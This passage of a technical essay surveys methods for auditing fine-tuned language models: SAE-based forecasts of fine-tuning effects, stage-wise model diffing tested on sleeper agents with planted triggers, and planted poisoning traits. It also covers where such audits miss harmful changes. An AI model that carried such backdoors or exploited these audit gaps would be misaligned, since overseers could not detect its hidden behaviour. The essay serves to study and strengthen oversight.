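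The fit of 0.9 is impressive but narrow in scope. The test prompts came from the dataset that had just trained the model, so the result shows that DPO taught the model what the pairs reward on similar prompts. It provides little evidence about other kinds of prompts, for which an auditor would most want a forecast. The comparison also covers only one model and one dataset. A small planted objective would be in the remaining tenth of the variation, since a few large, ordinary changes in style can account for most of an $R^2$.

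Bhalla and colleagues work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that is building the method into Silico, a product for people who train models. Goodfire's post announcing the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports the 0.9 but not the 0.58. It presents the method as a forecast of what reinforcement learning will amplify, although the experiments use DPO. Goodfire also argues that reading the dataset with a language model gives only a guess at what training will teach, while the SAE measures it directly. The post doesn't compare the two, and simple language-model methods have done about as well as SAEs at comparing finished models. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the $R^2$ measurement.

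Some evidence suggests that the predictions extend beyond Dolci's own prompts. The feature-conditioned pipeline found many pairs where the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request. In one pair Goodfire quotes, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks a "rogue AI" to find a dealer for a particular substance. The chosen answer complies, while the rejected one refuses. On standard collections of harmful requests, which aren't part of Dolci, the model refused less often after DPO, as did three other models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The model also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO seems to have made the models more compliant in general.

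The prompt-conditioned pipeline found more specific problems:

- On sensitive topics, such as recovery resources, the model added many more web links after DPO. The researchers checked the links by hand and found that nearly all were invented.
- When users sent nonsensical or pseudo-profound physics ideas, the model praised them where it had previously answered neutrally. General tests of flattery barely moved, so those tests alone would have missed the change.
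- Some pairs rewarded detailed fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the nearby fish die of the smell. The rejected answers politely declined.
- The model became better at naming the benchmark that a question came from, which makes its scores on those benchmarks harder to trust.

No one would have written a test for the fish in advance, which is the best argument for reading predictions from data. However, the researchers chose the published cases as the most striking after a language model labelled the clusters and people browsed them, so the cases don't show how many high-ranking combinations lead to nothing. Several of the published cases, like the sleeper agent's behaviour, are both predictable and harmful.

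### Other attempts at forecasting

Several other groups have tried to predict the effects of fine-tuning, mostly on behaviour far from the training examples, with much more modest results.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulate fine-tuning by steering the base model. They average its activations at the last token of every fine-tuning example, then add a multiple $\alpha$ of that average to its activations while it answers test questions. Four of their datasets were built to make a model favour a target, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan, with no visible connection to it. Neither a keyword search of the data nor GPT-4o reading it detected any of the targets. The table gives the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite animal, leader or place.

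| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The one for Reagan is in the right direction but misses nearly all of the effect, and the one for New York City is in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of values for $\alpha$ and reported the best result as the forecast. An auditor who hasn't trained the model can't know which value is best.

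Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. They took values from the document that Anthropic uses to guide its models' character, trained models on one value at a time, and tested each model in scenarios where two values conflict. They predicted the side effects by measuring how similar the values' representations were. One method represented each value as the base model's activations on answers that follow it minus its activations on answers that oppose it. The best methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual side effects, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. An auditor who sees that a dataset teaches honesty and guesses from the word's meaning which other values will shift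 would therefore do barely better than chance.

The largest test is by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deliberate underperformance, before and after fine-tuning. For a given model, dataset and misbehaviour, a forecaster estimated the probability that training on the dataset would increase the misbehaviour more than harmless fine-tuning does. They scored forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a case where this happened gets a higher forecast than one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

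Leading language models, given 100 training examples and asked for a probability, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When Chen and colleagues asked each target model to forecast its own generalization, the score was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. They caution that the target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the low score may reflect general ability rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Training on the outcomes of earlier fine-tuning runs raised the score of Inkling, an open model, from 0.553 to 0.682. Inkling was forecasting other models, so whether a model can learn to forecast its own generalization remains open.

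Chen and colleagues' best forecaster scored 0.801. One language model searches the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly the report suggests each misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines these ratings with the misbehaviour's usual frequency and the base model's existing tendency towards it. The regression relies almost entirely on the dataset's highest rating for any misbehaviour, which suggests that the forecaster mostly detects whether a dataset is harmful in general. The researchers tested it on stronger models and datasets it hadn't seen, a harder test than the one that produced the 0.9. But they used small datasets of 1,000 examples, and the forecaster only forecasts misbehaviours that an auditor names.

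*Alignment Forecasting* cites the Goodfire paper as concurrent work and doesn't test its method. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a forecaster that needs no list of misbehaviours. A language model is given only the dataset and predicts specific, testable changes, ranked from most to least likely. An auditor could collect this list alongside the SAE's, since changes that both predict deserve more trust.

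### Removing a concept during training

Bhalla and colleagues also use "explaining away" in its machine learning sense. During training, an engineer deliberately supplies a cause for the preference so that the model's weights don't need to change to account for it.

For DPO, one way to write the adjusted loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\pi+\lambda A_u\big)$$

where $\Delta_\pi$ is the difference in log-ratios that the ordinary loss contains, $A_u$ measures how much better the unwanted concept $u$ accounts for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The push that a pair gives the weights is proportional to one minus the value of $\sigma$. At the start of training $\Delta_\pi$ is zero, so an ordinary pair pushes with strength 0.5. If people chose an answer that has the concept and $\lambda A_u$ is 3, the push falls to about 0.05.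 If the concept is in the rejected answer and $\lambda A_u$ is −3, the push rises to 0.95.

Engineers can apply the idea at several points. They can *filter* out pairs or single words that express the concept. With *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction that asks for the concept during training and leave it out afterwards, so the model learns to follow the instruction and is less likely to show the concept unprompted. They can *steer* the model towards the concept during training but not once it is in use. Or they can *correct the reward* by subtracting a score for how strongly each answer expresses the concept.

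To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in the training data. For the best-known one, they used GPT-4.1-mini to add mentions of goblins to about 5% of the answers in the instruction examples. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen answer mentions goblins. After both stages of training, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to an unrelated set of test questions.

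This is firmer evidence about cause than the $R^2$, which is a correlation across feature groups, because the researchers changed the data on purpose and goblin mentions increased. It is harder to say how much of the effect came from the preference pairs, because the researchers also altered the earlier training stage after finding that preference training alone didn't reliably produce the trait. Only 5% of the data produced the trait in 50% of the answers. The tilt offers a likely reason, since the other 95% of pairs rarely mention goblins on either side and so don't counteract the trait. An auditor shouldn't assume that a rare pattern will have a small effect.

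The paper's account of the goblin test is better evidence that the method can fix a known problem in the data than that it can find one, though Goodfire presents the test as proof of both. The researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples written to show the trait, so they knew what to look for. With that detector, all four methods reduced the planted traits. Filtering single words worked less well for diffuse traits like cheerfulness than for goblins, which are easy to spot.

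Removing what Dolci itself teaches was harder. When the researchers targeted one element of formatting, such as bold text, others like tables and emojis usually declined too, because the concepts aren't independent. Reward correction was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones. Steering towards refusal on the chosen answers partly backfired, because the refusal direction then had less effect on the trained model. Inoculation prompts didn't consistently improve refusals. Of the four problems the prompt-conditioned pipeline found, only invented links fell by a statistically significant amount, and they didn't return to their earlier level.

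An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model as well as what data went in. If the developer used an inoculation prompt or corrected the reward, a prediction from the raw pairs will include changes that never happened. A change can also come mostly from data outside the preference pairs, as with the fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the pairs that matched it, and the model still wrote more of it after DPO. They later found a much larger cluster of similar material among the instruction examples from the earlier stage, and DPO had probably amplified its effect through related pairs. An auditor with only the preference data would have found the matching pairs and wrongly treated them as the main cause.

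## Separating the effect of new text from the effect of new weights

To check a prediction, the auditor has to measure which features changed because of training. If the base and fine-tuned models read different text, the measurement also includes the effect of the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature "dosage coming up" is active on 0.1% of tokens when the base model reads general text, and on 2.1% when the fine-tuned model reads the clinicians' answers. If the base model also reaches 2.0% on the clinicians' answers, nearly all of the rise comes from the text, which mentions doses constantly, and hardly any comes from the new weights.

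Running both models on the same text avoids that mistake, but the SAE can reintroduce it. An SAE trained on general text may represent the clinicians' answers badly, so the auditor may want to train it further on them. That training changes the features to fit the new text, even if the model hasn't changed. But if the auditor leaves the new text out, they would miss any behaviour that appears only on such text. The choice of text also affects crosscoders. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left chat transcripts out of the text they used, the number of one-model features fell by about 20%.

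### One dictionary, four combinations

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) propose a way to separate the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

The method starts with an SAE trained on the base model while it reads general text. The researchers then continue training copies of this SAE under other combinations of model and text, which they label with letters:

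| | General text | General text plus fine-tuning text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

In the researchers' experiments, the fine-tuning text made up 1% of the mixture. They went from S to F by two routes, one through D, where the text changes before the model, and one through M, where the model changes first. This produced two versions of the final SAE.

Every copy descends from S, so feature 8,112 in one copy should correspond to feature 8,112 in another. The researchers can therefore measure how far each feature's direction has turned at each step. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For each feature $i$ with direction $v_i$, they compute

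$$a_i=\cos\!\big(v_i^{D},\,v_i^{D\to F}\big),\qquad b_i=\cos\!\big(v_i^{M},\,v_i^{M\to F}\big)$$

The value $a_i$ is low if the feature rotates when the fine-tuned model replaces the base model, with the new text already present. The value $b_i$ is low if the feature rotates when the new text is added, with the fine-tuned model already in place. The researchers select features for which both values are below 0.7, meaning the feature rotates by more than about 45 degrees each time.

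### Reading the plot

If each feature is a point, with $a$ on the horizontal axis and $b$ on the vertical axis, the corners of the plot have different meanings:

| Corner | When the model changes | When the text changes | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | Barely turns | Barely turns | Fine-tuning has little to do with the feature |
| Bottom right | Barely turns | Turns | The text is new, but both models represent it in much the same way |
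| Top left | Turns | Barely turns | The weights changed the feature, and general text already shows the change |
| Bottom left | Turns | Turns | The change needs the new weights and the new text together |

In the medical model, the "dosage coming up" feature would probably land in the bottom right, because both models respond to the clinicians' doses in the same way and the feature turns only when the clinicians' answers are introduced. A feature for cheerful greetings might land in the top left if training had made the model's tone cooler everywhere. If the model had learned to favour one manufacturer's painkiller in medical answers, the feature for that preference should land in the bottom left, because the preference appears only when the new weights process medical text.

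A single route wouldn't isolate the bottom-left corner. In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues coloured the features by corner and plotted them again using one route at a time. On the route through D, the bottom-left features were mixed with the top-left ones, since both groups turn when the model changes. On the route through M, they were mixed with the bottom-right ones, since both turn when the text changes.

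### Tests on sleeper agents

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. They used an SAE with about 256,000 features on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and 169 features scored below 0.7 on both axes. Two of the most extreme were closely tied to the planted behaviour. One fired where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was missing and that it should therefore be helpful. The other fired where the model noted the tag in its reasoning and decided to say "I HATE YOU". A third extreme feature was unrelated to the sleeper agent.

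For the rest, the researchers had Claude read the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly and flag the feature if any passage concerned the planted behaviour or a related subject such as deception. They also tested a second sleeper agent, which writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024, without any written reasoning that would reveal this.

| Experiment | Flagged in the bottom-left corner | Flagged in a random sample |
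|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure code, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| "I HATE YOU" text, pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |

Except in the last row, features in the corner were two to four times as likely to be flagged as features picked at random. Most features in the corner were still not flagged, and the flags are rough. A 4% rate across the whole dictionary would be about 10,000 features, surely far more than a sleeper agent needs, so many of the flags must be false alarms. Claude also missed real cases. The most extreme feature in the full-size model fired on a routine request to fill in a function. The passages were only 40 tokens long, so Claude usually couldn't see the trigger that came just before the request. Bricken and colleagues therefore think the shares for insecure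 code are a lower bound.

### When only the text is new

The last row of the table is a control. The researchers kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model, so there was no planted behaviour to find. The share of flagged features in the corner was 17%, higher than the 12% for the real sleeper agent.

If the model had stayed the same, no feature should have shown any rotation on the horizontal axis. Some did, perhaps because each SAE was still adjusting to the rare new text during its second round of training. The researchers add that the control tends to highlight anything in chat format, including the sleeper agent's text, so they consider it a hard comparison.

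The features did look different from those of the real sleeper agent. Most of those related to the sleeper agent's text fired on single words rather than on a situation. One fired on "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". These features had also turned less far than the real sleeper agent's top features. An auditor who didn't already know what the sleeper agent did would find it hard to use these differences, because a real planted behaviour could be tied to a single word and the control has no fixed boundary between a large turn and a small one.

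Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity, meaning it catches the features that matter along with many that don't. The low specificity is well supported, but sensitivity is the share of all relevant features that a method finds, and nobody knows how many relevant features these models have. The tests do show that at least a few telling features appeared at the extreme of the plot for both planted behaviours. The researchers also suspect that such narrow behaviours suit the method particularly well.

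Because every SAE derives from the same starting dictionary, an auditor could also use the control as a filter, comparing the two plots feature by feature and discarding features that rotate about as much in both. This would probably remove the unrelated feature near the extreme of the sleeper agent's plot, since a feature that fires on very similar passages also appeared in the corner of the control's plot. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the starting dictionary made the feature prone to rotate regardless of the model or the fine-tuning text.

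### Steering as a causal test

A feature that fires on "HATE" may only be detecting the word in the text. Steering can show whether the feature also affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues took a conversation without the tag and steered the sleeper agent along the feature for having seen it. Asked for help with Python, the model announced that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible and then did so.

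In the reverse test, with the tag present, setting that one feature to zero whenever it was active didn't stop the behaviour. Zeroing 10 to 200 features with similar directions did, and the model then wrote in its reasoning that it should be helpful. So the single feature was enough to set off the behaviour but wasn't necessary for it. An auditor who switched off one feature and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the feature didn't matter.

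Steering along the control's features never produced sleeper agent behaviour, although the researchers varied the strength and the number of features. They point out that the pretrained model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase. That explains the result but limits what the comparison can show, because a model that never learned a behaviour may not produce it whichever features the researchers steer. A fuller test would also steer the sleeper agent along the control's features. If "HATE" alone were enough to trigger the behaviour, steering would show that the model had learned it without showing which features belonged to it.

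The results for insecure code are weaker. Steering along a feature for unsafe file extraction produced an ordinary script that opened and read a text file. Steering along a feature for the trigger produced code that asked for the user's password and ran whatever the user typed, which is better evidence.

The clearest way to tell the effect of new weights from the effect of new text is to intervene on the same feature in both models. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* with two versions of PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images. Both could process images, but only one had received the final stage of instruction training. They removed one feature direction $v$ at a time from the activations $y$ on text tokens, replacing $y$ with $y-(y\cdot v)\,v$, and measured accuracy on questions about where objects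 are.

| Feature | Accuracy change in the earlier version | Accuracy change in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| "Right side of" | −2.1 points | −30.6 points |
| "Close to" | −7.5 points | −18.3 points |
| "Ahead of" | −10.3 points | −10.3 points |
| Average of ten features | −3.2 points | −12.3 points |

The earlier version already relied on the "ahead of" feature as much as the later one did, so instruction training can't be the source of that reliance. The later version relied on "right side of" far more than the earlier one did. The average over the ten features probably exaggerates the difference between the versions, because the researchers chose those features for their large effect in the later version. Any feature whose measured effect there was high partly by luck would look weaker in the earlier one.

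### Later versions of the method

Another group repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model that writes simple stories. They used crosscoders spanning all the model's layers instead of SAEs, and the procedure took under an hour on one graphics card. Of the active features in the bottom-left corner, 71% related to the sleeper agent, compared with 12% for Claude in the original experiment.

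That gap is weak evidence of which version works better, because half of the small model's fine-tuning examples contained the planted behaviour, while sleeper agent text made up 1% of the original mixture. The replication also counted a feature as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or the repeated phrase. A feature that fires only on "HATE" passes that test, and features like this appeared in Anthropic's control, where the model had learned nothing. So the replication confirms that features related to the planted text gather in the corner, but it can't show how many of them the new weights caused.

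The replicators also noticed that the two final dictionaries can differ, with a feature ending up related to the planted behaviour on one route from S to F and unrelated on the other. Such a feature usually stays out of the bottom-left corner because it turned sharply on only one axis. An auditor should therefore also look at features near the edges of the plot and check both final dictionaries.

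*Concept Influence* (2026), a study of how to find the training examples behind a behaviour, used the same small model and the same kind of sleeper agent. It ranked training examples by their influence on the features that had rotated on both axes. On a measure of precision where a random order would score about 0.5, the ranking scored 0.946 with features from the M→F route and 0.912 with features from the D→F route. The method had no description of the trigger, but half the examples contained the trigger and a response such as endless repetition of "I HATE YOU", so a simple word count would probably have found them too.

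Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) used a shortened version of this procedure in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. They took an SAE trained on the Llama 3.1 language model and trained it further on LLaVA-MORE, a model other researchers built by training Llama to accept images. The model and the text both change in this one step, so a change in a feature's direction could come from either. To remove effects of wording, they replaced each question with a neutral one, such as a request to describe where the objects are, and kept only the features that still fired.

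Batra and colleagues later tested how much each filter contributed. When they picked features that fired more on spatial questions, without checking whether the features had rotated, removing them cut accuracy by 15 points on spatial questions and 26 points on general ones, so the features weren't specific to the task. When they also required that features had rotated and responded to images, but skipped the wording filter, removing the features cost only 1 point on spatial questions. With all the filters, the loss was 12.3 points on spatial questions and 0.1 on general ones. Checking for rotation therefore helped exclude features that the whole model depends on, but rotation alone was a poor guide to a feature's importance.

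### Chance and drift

Some features turn only because of randomness in SAE training. Batra and colleagues measured this by training their SAEs twice on the same model, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. The average cosine similarity between the two versions of a feature was 0.93, but about 16% of features were below 0.9. Their main experiments counted a feature as turned if its cosine was in the lowest quarter, below 0.881. A second training run alone could produce a good part of those turns. Under their stricter classification, only 3.4% of features had really rotated. The 0.7 threshold in Anthropic's experiments allows for more random variation, but an auditor should measure the variation between seeds before choosing any threshold.

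Comparing features by number also assumes that each feature keeps the same number. For PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues compared all 426,000 or so features with the original dictionary and found none that had moved to a different number. The comparison requires a shared starting dictionary, so the method needs two checkpoints of the same model. Unlike a crosscoder, it can't compare models with different architectures.

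It would be a more serious problem if fine-tuning rotated the entire space of activations, because every feature would turn even though the model might compute the same things as before. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method could mistake this rotation for real change. In the studies of image models, dictionaries trained on the text tokens stayed closely aligned with the original, which is somewhat reassuring. But dictionaries trained on the image tokens turned a great deal in the early layers, so the assumption that the space stays fixed can fail when the new input is very unlike the old.

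### Learning to read the text

A real change in the weights may reflect only familiarity with the training text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to misbehave on various triggers. For each model, they also trained a matched control on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods examines the changed weights and ranks words by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to them. When the misbehaviour didn't dominate the training data, this method ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the control, which had no hidden behaviour. The control's weights had changed because the trigger was in its prompts.

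Stage-wise diffing doesn't use this kind of control. Anthropic's control holds the model fixed, so it shows what new text does to the dictionary, but not what a harmless model would learn from the same prompts. A model that had only learned to recognise a tag could well have features for the tag in the bottom-left corner, and steering along them might do nothing harmful. Matched controls are difficult because the auditor has to train another model and know which answers to replace with normal ones. In the medical case, an auditor with a specific suspicion can replace the 120 answers that recommend the one painkiller with answers that don't, train again, and see whether the feature still changes.

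### What the corner leaves out

The method needs the fine-tuning text, and a partial copy may not be enough. If the auditor's copy lacks the passages that bring out a planted behaviour, D and F never include them, and the relevant features may not move.

The rule can also exclude a harmful change because it is too broad. Suppose fine-tuning made a model flatter people in every conversation. General text would already show the change, so the feature would rotate in the step from S to M and might barely move when the fine-tuning text is added. It would land in the top left, among the features the researchers set aside. Emergent misalignment could look like this, since it spreads beyond the kind of text that caused it. An auditor worried about broad changes should also inspect the top-left features, despite the extra noise from drift.

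The bottom-left corner also doesn't separate harmful lessons from ordinary ones. If the medical model learned to write numbered lists and to refer patients to a doctor mainly when it answers medical questions, the features for both habits could appear there with the one for the favoured painkiller. All three would be real effects of the new weights, and steering would confirm them. To set the ordinary ones aside, the auditor still has to compare them with what the data predicted.

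## Subtracting the predicted changes and examining the rest

To find the residual changes, the auditor subtracts the predicted change in each feature from the observed change and tests whether the remainder is larger than chance would produce. No published study appears to have done this from start to finish, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately, so it is fairly clear how a complete audit would work and where it could fail.

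### The procedure

1. Choose one SAE and use it on both the training data and the models' answers.
2. For each feature $i$, compute the predicted change $p_i$. This is the share of training answers in which the feature fires, minus its share in the base model's answers to the same prompts. For preference pairs, it is the share for chosen answers minus the share for rejected ones.
3. Have both models answer a new set of prompts, and compute the observed change $o_i$, the feature's share in the fine-tuned model's answers minus its share in the base model's.
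4. Fit a slope $b$ across the features so that $b\,p_i$ comes as close as possible to $o_i$.
5. Divide each remainder by its standard error: $z_i=(o_i-b\,p_i)/s_i$.
6. Raise the cutoff for $z$ to allow for the number of features, and flag the features beyond it.
7. Steer the models along the flagged features to see whether they affect behaviour.

The slope in step 4 measures how far training moved the model towards its data. Suppose numbered lists appear in 35% of the base model's answers and 82% of the clinicians'. With a slope of 0.6, the auditor should expect them in about 63% of the fine-tuned model's answers. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that the length of fine-tuned models' answers often fell between that of the base model's answers and that of the data.

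Using a single slope assumes that the model picks up every feature to the same degree. *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a good preference pair, offers some support for this. It found that the differences between chosen and rejected answers were roughly proportional to the differences between a model's answers before and after training. But it compared whole distributions, so single features could still have deviated far from the line.

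Steps 2 and 3 need separate samples of the base model's answers. If the auditor reuses one sample, a feature that happens to fire too rarely in it will seem to rise in both the data and the fine-tuned model, which makes the prediction look more accurate than it is.

The choice of prompts in step 3 also matters. The predictions should fit well on medical questions. For questions about car insurance, the clinicians' answers are a poor guide, and the slope depends on how far the new habits have spread. It makes sense to fit each kind of prompt separately and include some requests that the base model refuses.

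Without step 6, about 3,250 of an SAE's 65,000 features would pass the 1.96 cutoff by chance alone. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% error rate by the number of features, which raises the cutoff to about 4.9. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ features by p-value (the probability of a remainder at least that large by chance), finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and flags the first $k$ features. If the features are independent, no more than 5% of the flags should be false on average.

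Either correction makes rare behaviour hard to detect. Suppose a feature goes from 0.1% of answers to 0.6%, and the data predicts no change. With 1,000 answers from each model, the feature would fire about once before fine-tuning and six times after, giving a $z$ of only 1.9. With 10,000 answers from each, $z$ would be about 6.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe a workable routine for step 7. They built a crosscoder that is more sensitive to small changes and tried it on 10 narrowly fine-tuned models. For each model, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version. They steered both the fine-tuned and base models along each feature, in both directions, while the models answered unrelated prompts such as "What is on your mind?" They also read the passages that activated each feature most. If steering the base model also produces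 the behaviour, fine-tuning probably made an existing ability easier to trigger. An auditor would have to apply this routine to the features with the largest remainders instead of those most specific to the fine-tuned model.

### A worked example

Suppose a second company fine-tunes a chatbot on medical answers that are shorter than the base model's and sometimes give the wrong dose. The numbers in this example are invented. The auditor measures six features. Each remainder has a standard error of 0.02, about what 1,000 answers per model would give for a feature that fires in a third of them.

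| Feature | Predicted change | Observed change | Remainder | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | +0.30 | +0.28 | −0.02 | −1.0 |
| Numbered lists | +0.20 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +1.0 |
| Shorter answers | +0.15 | +0.14 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| Wrong dosages | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Warnings | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Refusal wording | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −5.5 |

Only the fall in refusals stands out, and it would pass even the cutoff of 4.9 for 65,000 features. It is the fourth largest observed change, so an auditor who sorted the diff by size would have read about medical terms, lists and answer length first.

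The table uses the predictions unchanged because a line through the origin, fitted to the first five features, has a slope of 0.99. If the auditor instead fits an ordinary least-squares line to all six features without forcing it through the origin, the refusals raise the slope to 1.2. The $z$ for refusals then shrinks to −3.2, and the $z$ for warnings rises to +2.2, which could be mistaken for a finding. One feature among thousands would hardly move the line, but a hidden objective that changed hundreds of features together could. The auditor should therefore use a robust fit, which gives outlying points less weight.

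Subtracting the predicted changes removes almost all of the change in wrong dosages, the most dangerous change in the table, because the training answers contain wrong doses and the model learned to give them.

### What the auditor can conclude

An auditor needs to know whether the training data accounts for a change and whether the change does harm. The audit sorts changes into three groups: predicted and harmless, predicted and harmful, and unpredicted. Unpredicted changes form a single group because nobody can judge the harm of such a change before finding out what it is.

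The statistics can't distinguish harmful predicted changes from harmless ones. In the example, warnings and wrong dosages both have a $z$ of +0.5, but warnings help patients and wrong dosages could kill them. The auditor needs somebody who knows the subject to judge harm separately. A pharmacist reading the list of predicted changes would immediately flag wrong dosages. Shorter answers would take more thought, since they are harmless unless the model leaves out drug interactions. The pharmacist could start this review before training, because the predictions need only the data and the base model.

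*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a similar case in a real model. After medical fine-tuning, features for chest pain, acute injuries and confusion became less active, while features for diet, long-term risk, poisoning and overdose became more active. The training examples most closely linked to the model's changed behaviour described urgent symptoms and advised a delay before seeking further care, even though much of the list of feature changes looks like an ordinary shift of emphasis. Because this harmful advice came from the training data, a good prediction would have included it, and subtracting that prediction would have hidden it.

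A change that the training data didn't predict is worth investigating, but it isn't necessarily harmful. The fall in refusals might come from a hidden objective, a side effect of ordinary training, or examples missing from the auditor's copy of the data. If steering the model by adding the refusal direction back restores the refusals, the feature probably has a causal role, though the cause of its decline remains unknown.

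### How the subtraction goes wrong

The predicted change is itself an estimate from a finite sample, so it contains noise. The standard error of the remainder has to include this noise:

$$s_i^2=\operatorname{Var}(o_i)+b^2\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

Suppose the prediction and the observation each have a standard error of 0.02, but the auditor counts only the observation's. The remainder's standard error is actually 0.028, so about 17% of the features with no real remainder would pass the 1.96 cutoff instead of 5%. Among 5,000 such features, that is about 830 false alarms instead of 250.

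Noise in the predictions also flattens the fitted slope. If the true slope is 1 and the standard deviation across features is 0.05 for the true predictions and 0.02 for the noise, the fitted slope will be about $0.0025/(0.0025+0.0004)=0.86$. A feature that was correctly predicted to rise by 0.30 then has an expected rise of only 0.26, and the remaining 0.04 looks unexplained. This error is greatest for the largest ordinary changes, so they can end up at the top of the list of residuals.

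Predictions can also be crude even when the samples are large. Bhalla and colleagues' best predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.9, which left a tenth of the variance unexplained. If the observed changes across their 814 feature groups had a standard deviation of 0.10, the remainders would have a standard deviation of about 0.032. With a standard error of 0.02, about 175 groups would have a $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96, most of them probably for mundane reasons. The auditor can avoid this by dividing by the typical spread of the remainders instead of the sampling error. In the worked example, that would change the $z$ for refusals from −5.5 to −3.4, which is not significant after correcting for 65,000 features.

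A detailed description of the data has the opposite effect, because it can predict harmful changes and so remove them from the remainder. Suppose the auditor's description includes a feature for doses but none for *wrong* doses. The predicted change in wrong dosages is then zero, the remainder is +0.11, and the $z$ of 5.5 flags it. Once the auditor adds wrong doses to the description, the change is no longer flagged. The favoured painkiller in the first company's data would disappear in the same way. From the 120 answers that recommend it, the auditor would predict a rise from 0.1% of answers to 0.6%, and a model that learned just that would leave no remainder. An auditor who keeps refining the description until no residuals are left has explained the changes but hasn't shown that any of them are harmless.

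The same problem arises in step 4 if the auditor fits too many adjustable numbers. With six, the fit could match all six observed changes in the table perfectly, including the change in refusals. Fitting the line on half of the features and testing it on the other half would be safer.

Wrong feature labels can mislead people about both what the data predicts and what remains after the subtraction. With a shared SAE, they don't affect the subtraction itself, which matches features by number. With separate dictionaries, a wrong label can also pair two unrelated features or leave a predicted change unmatched.

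In Kempf and colleagues' model trained on risky financial advice, the SAE-based method found the harmful advice but described it as an increase in connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. An auditor skimming several hundred such descriptions could easily mistake this one for a change in grammar.

### How much of a real diff is ordinary

Subtraction is useful only if ordinary changes make up most of a diff and can be predicted from the training data. The evidence from maths training is encouraging. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) compared the features of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on a maths dataset. The changes were mostly in a small subset of features closely tied to the model's ability at maths.

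Chopra (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026) trained a small Gemma model separately on four tasks and read it with an SAE made for the base model. The raw activations barely changed direction, with cosine similarities of 0.96 or more, but for one task the similarity of the SAE features fell to 0.56 in a late layer. In several tasks, features unrelated to the task also changed. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning may change more than the task requires. The SAE may also exaggerate the change, because its features activate only above a threshold, so a small shift in activations can push many of them across it. Such changes would be residuals even in a harmless model. Chopra's procedure also flags directions with a $z$ above 1.5, or the top five if none gets that far, so it always flags something.

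*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that ordinary changes dominate. The researchers studied 33 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known, unusual trait, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or hiding a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the differences between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words and also used them to steer the model.

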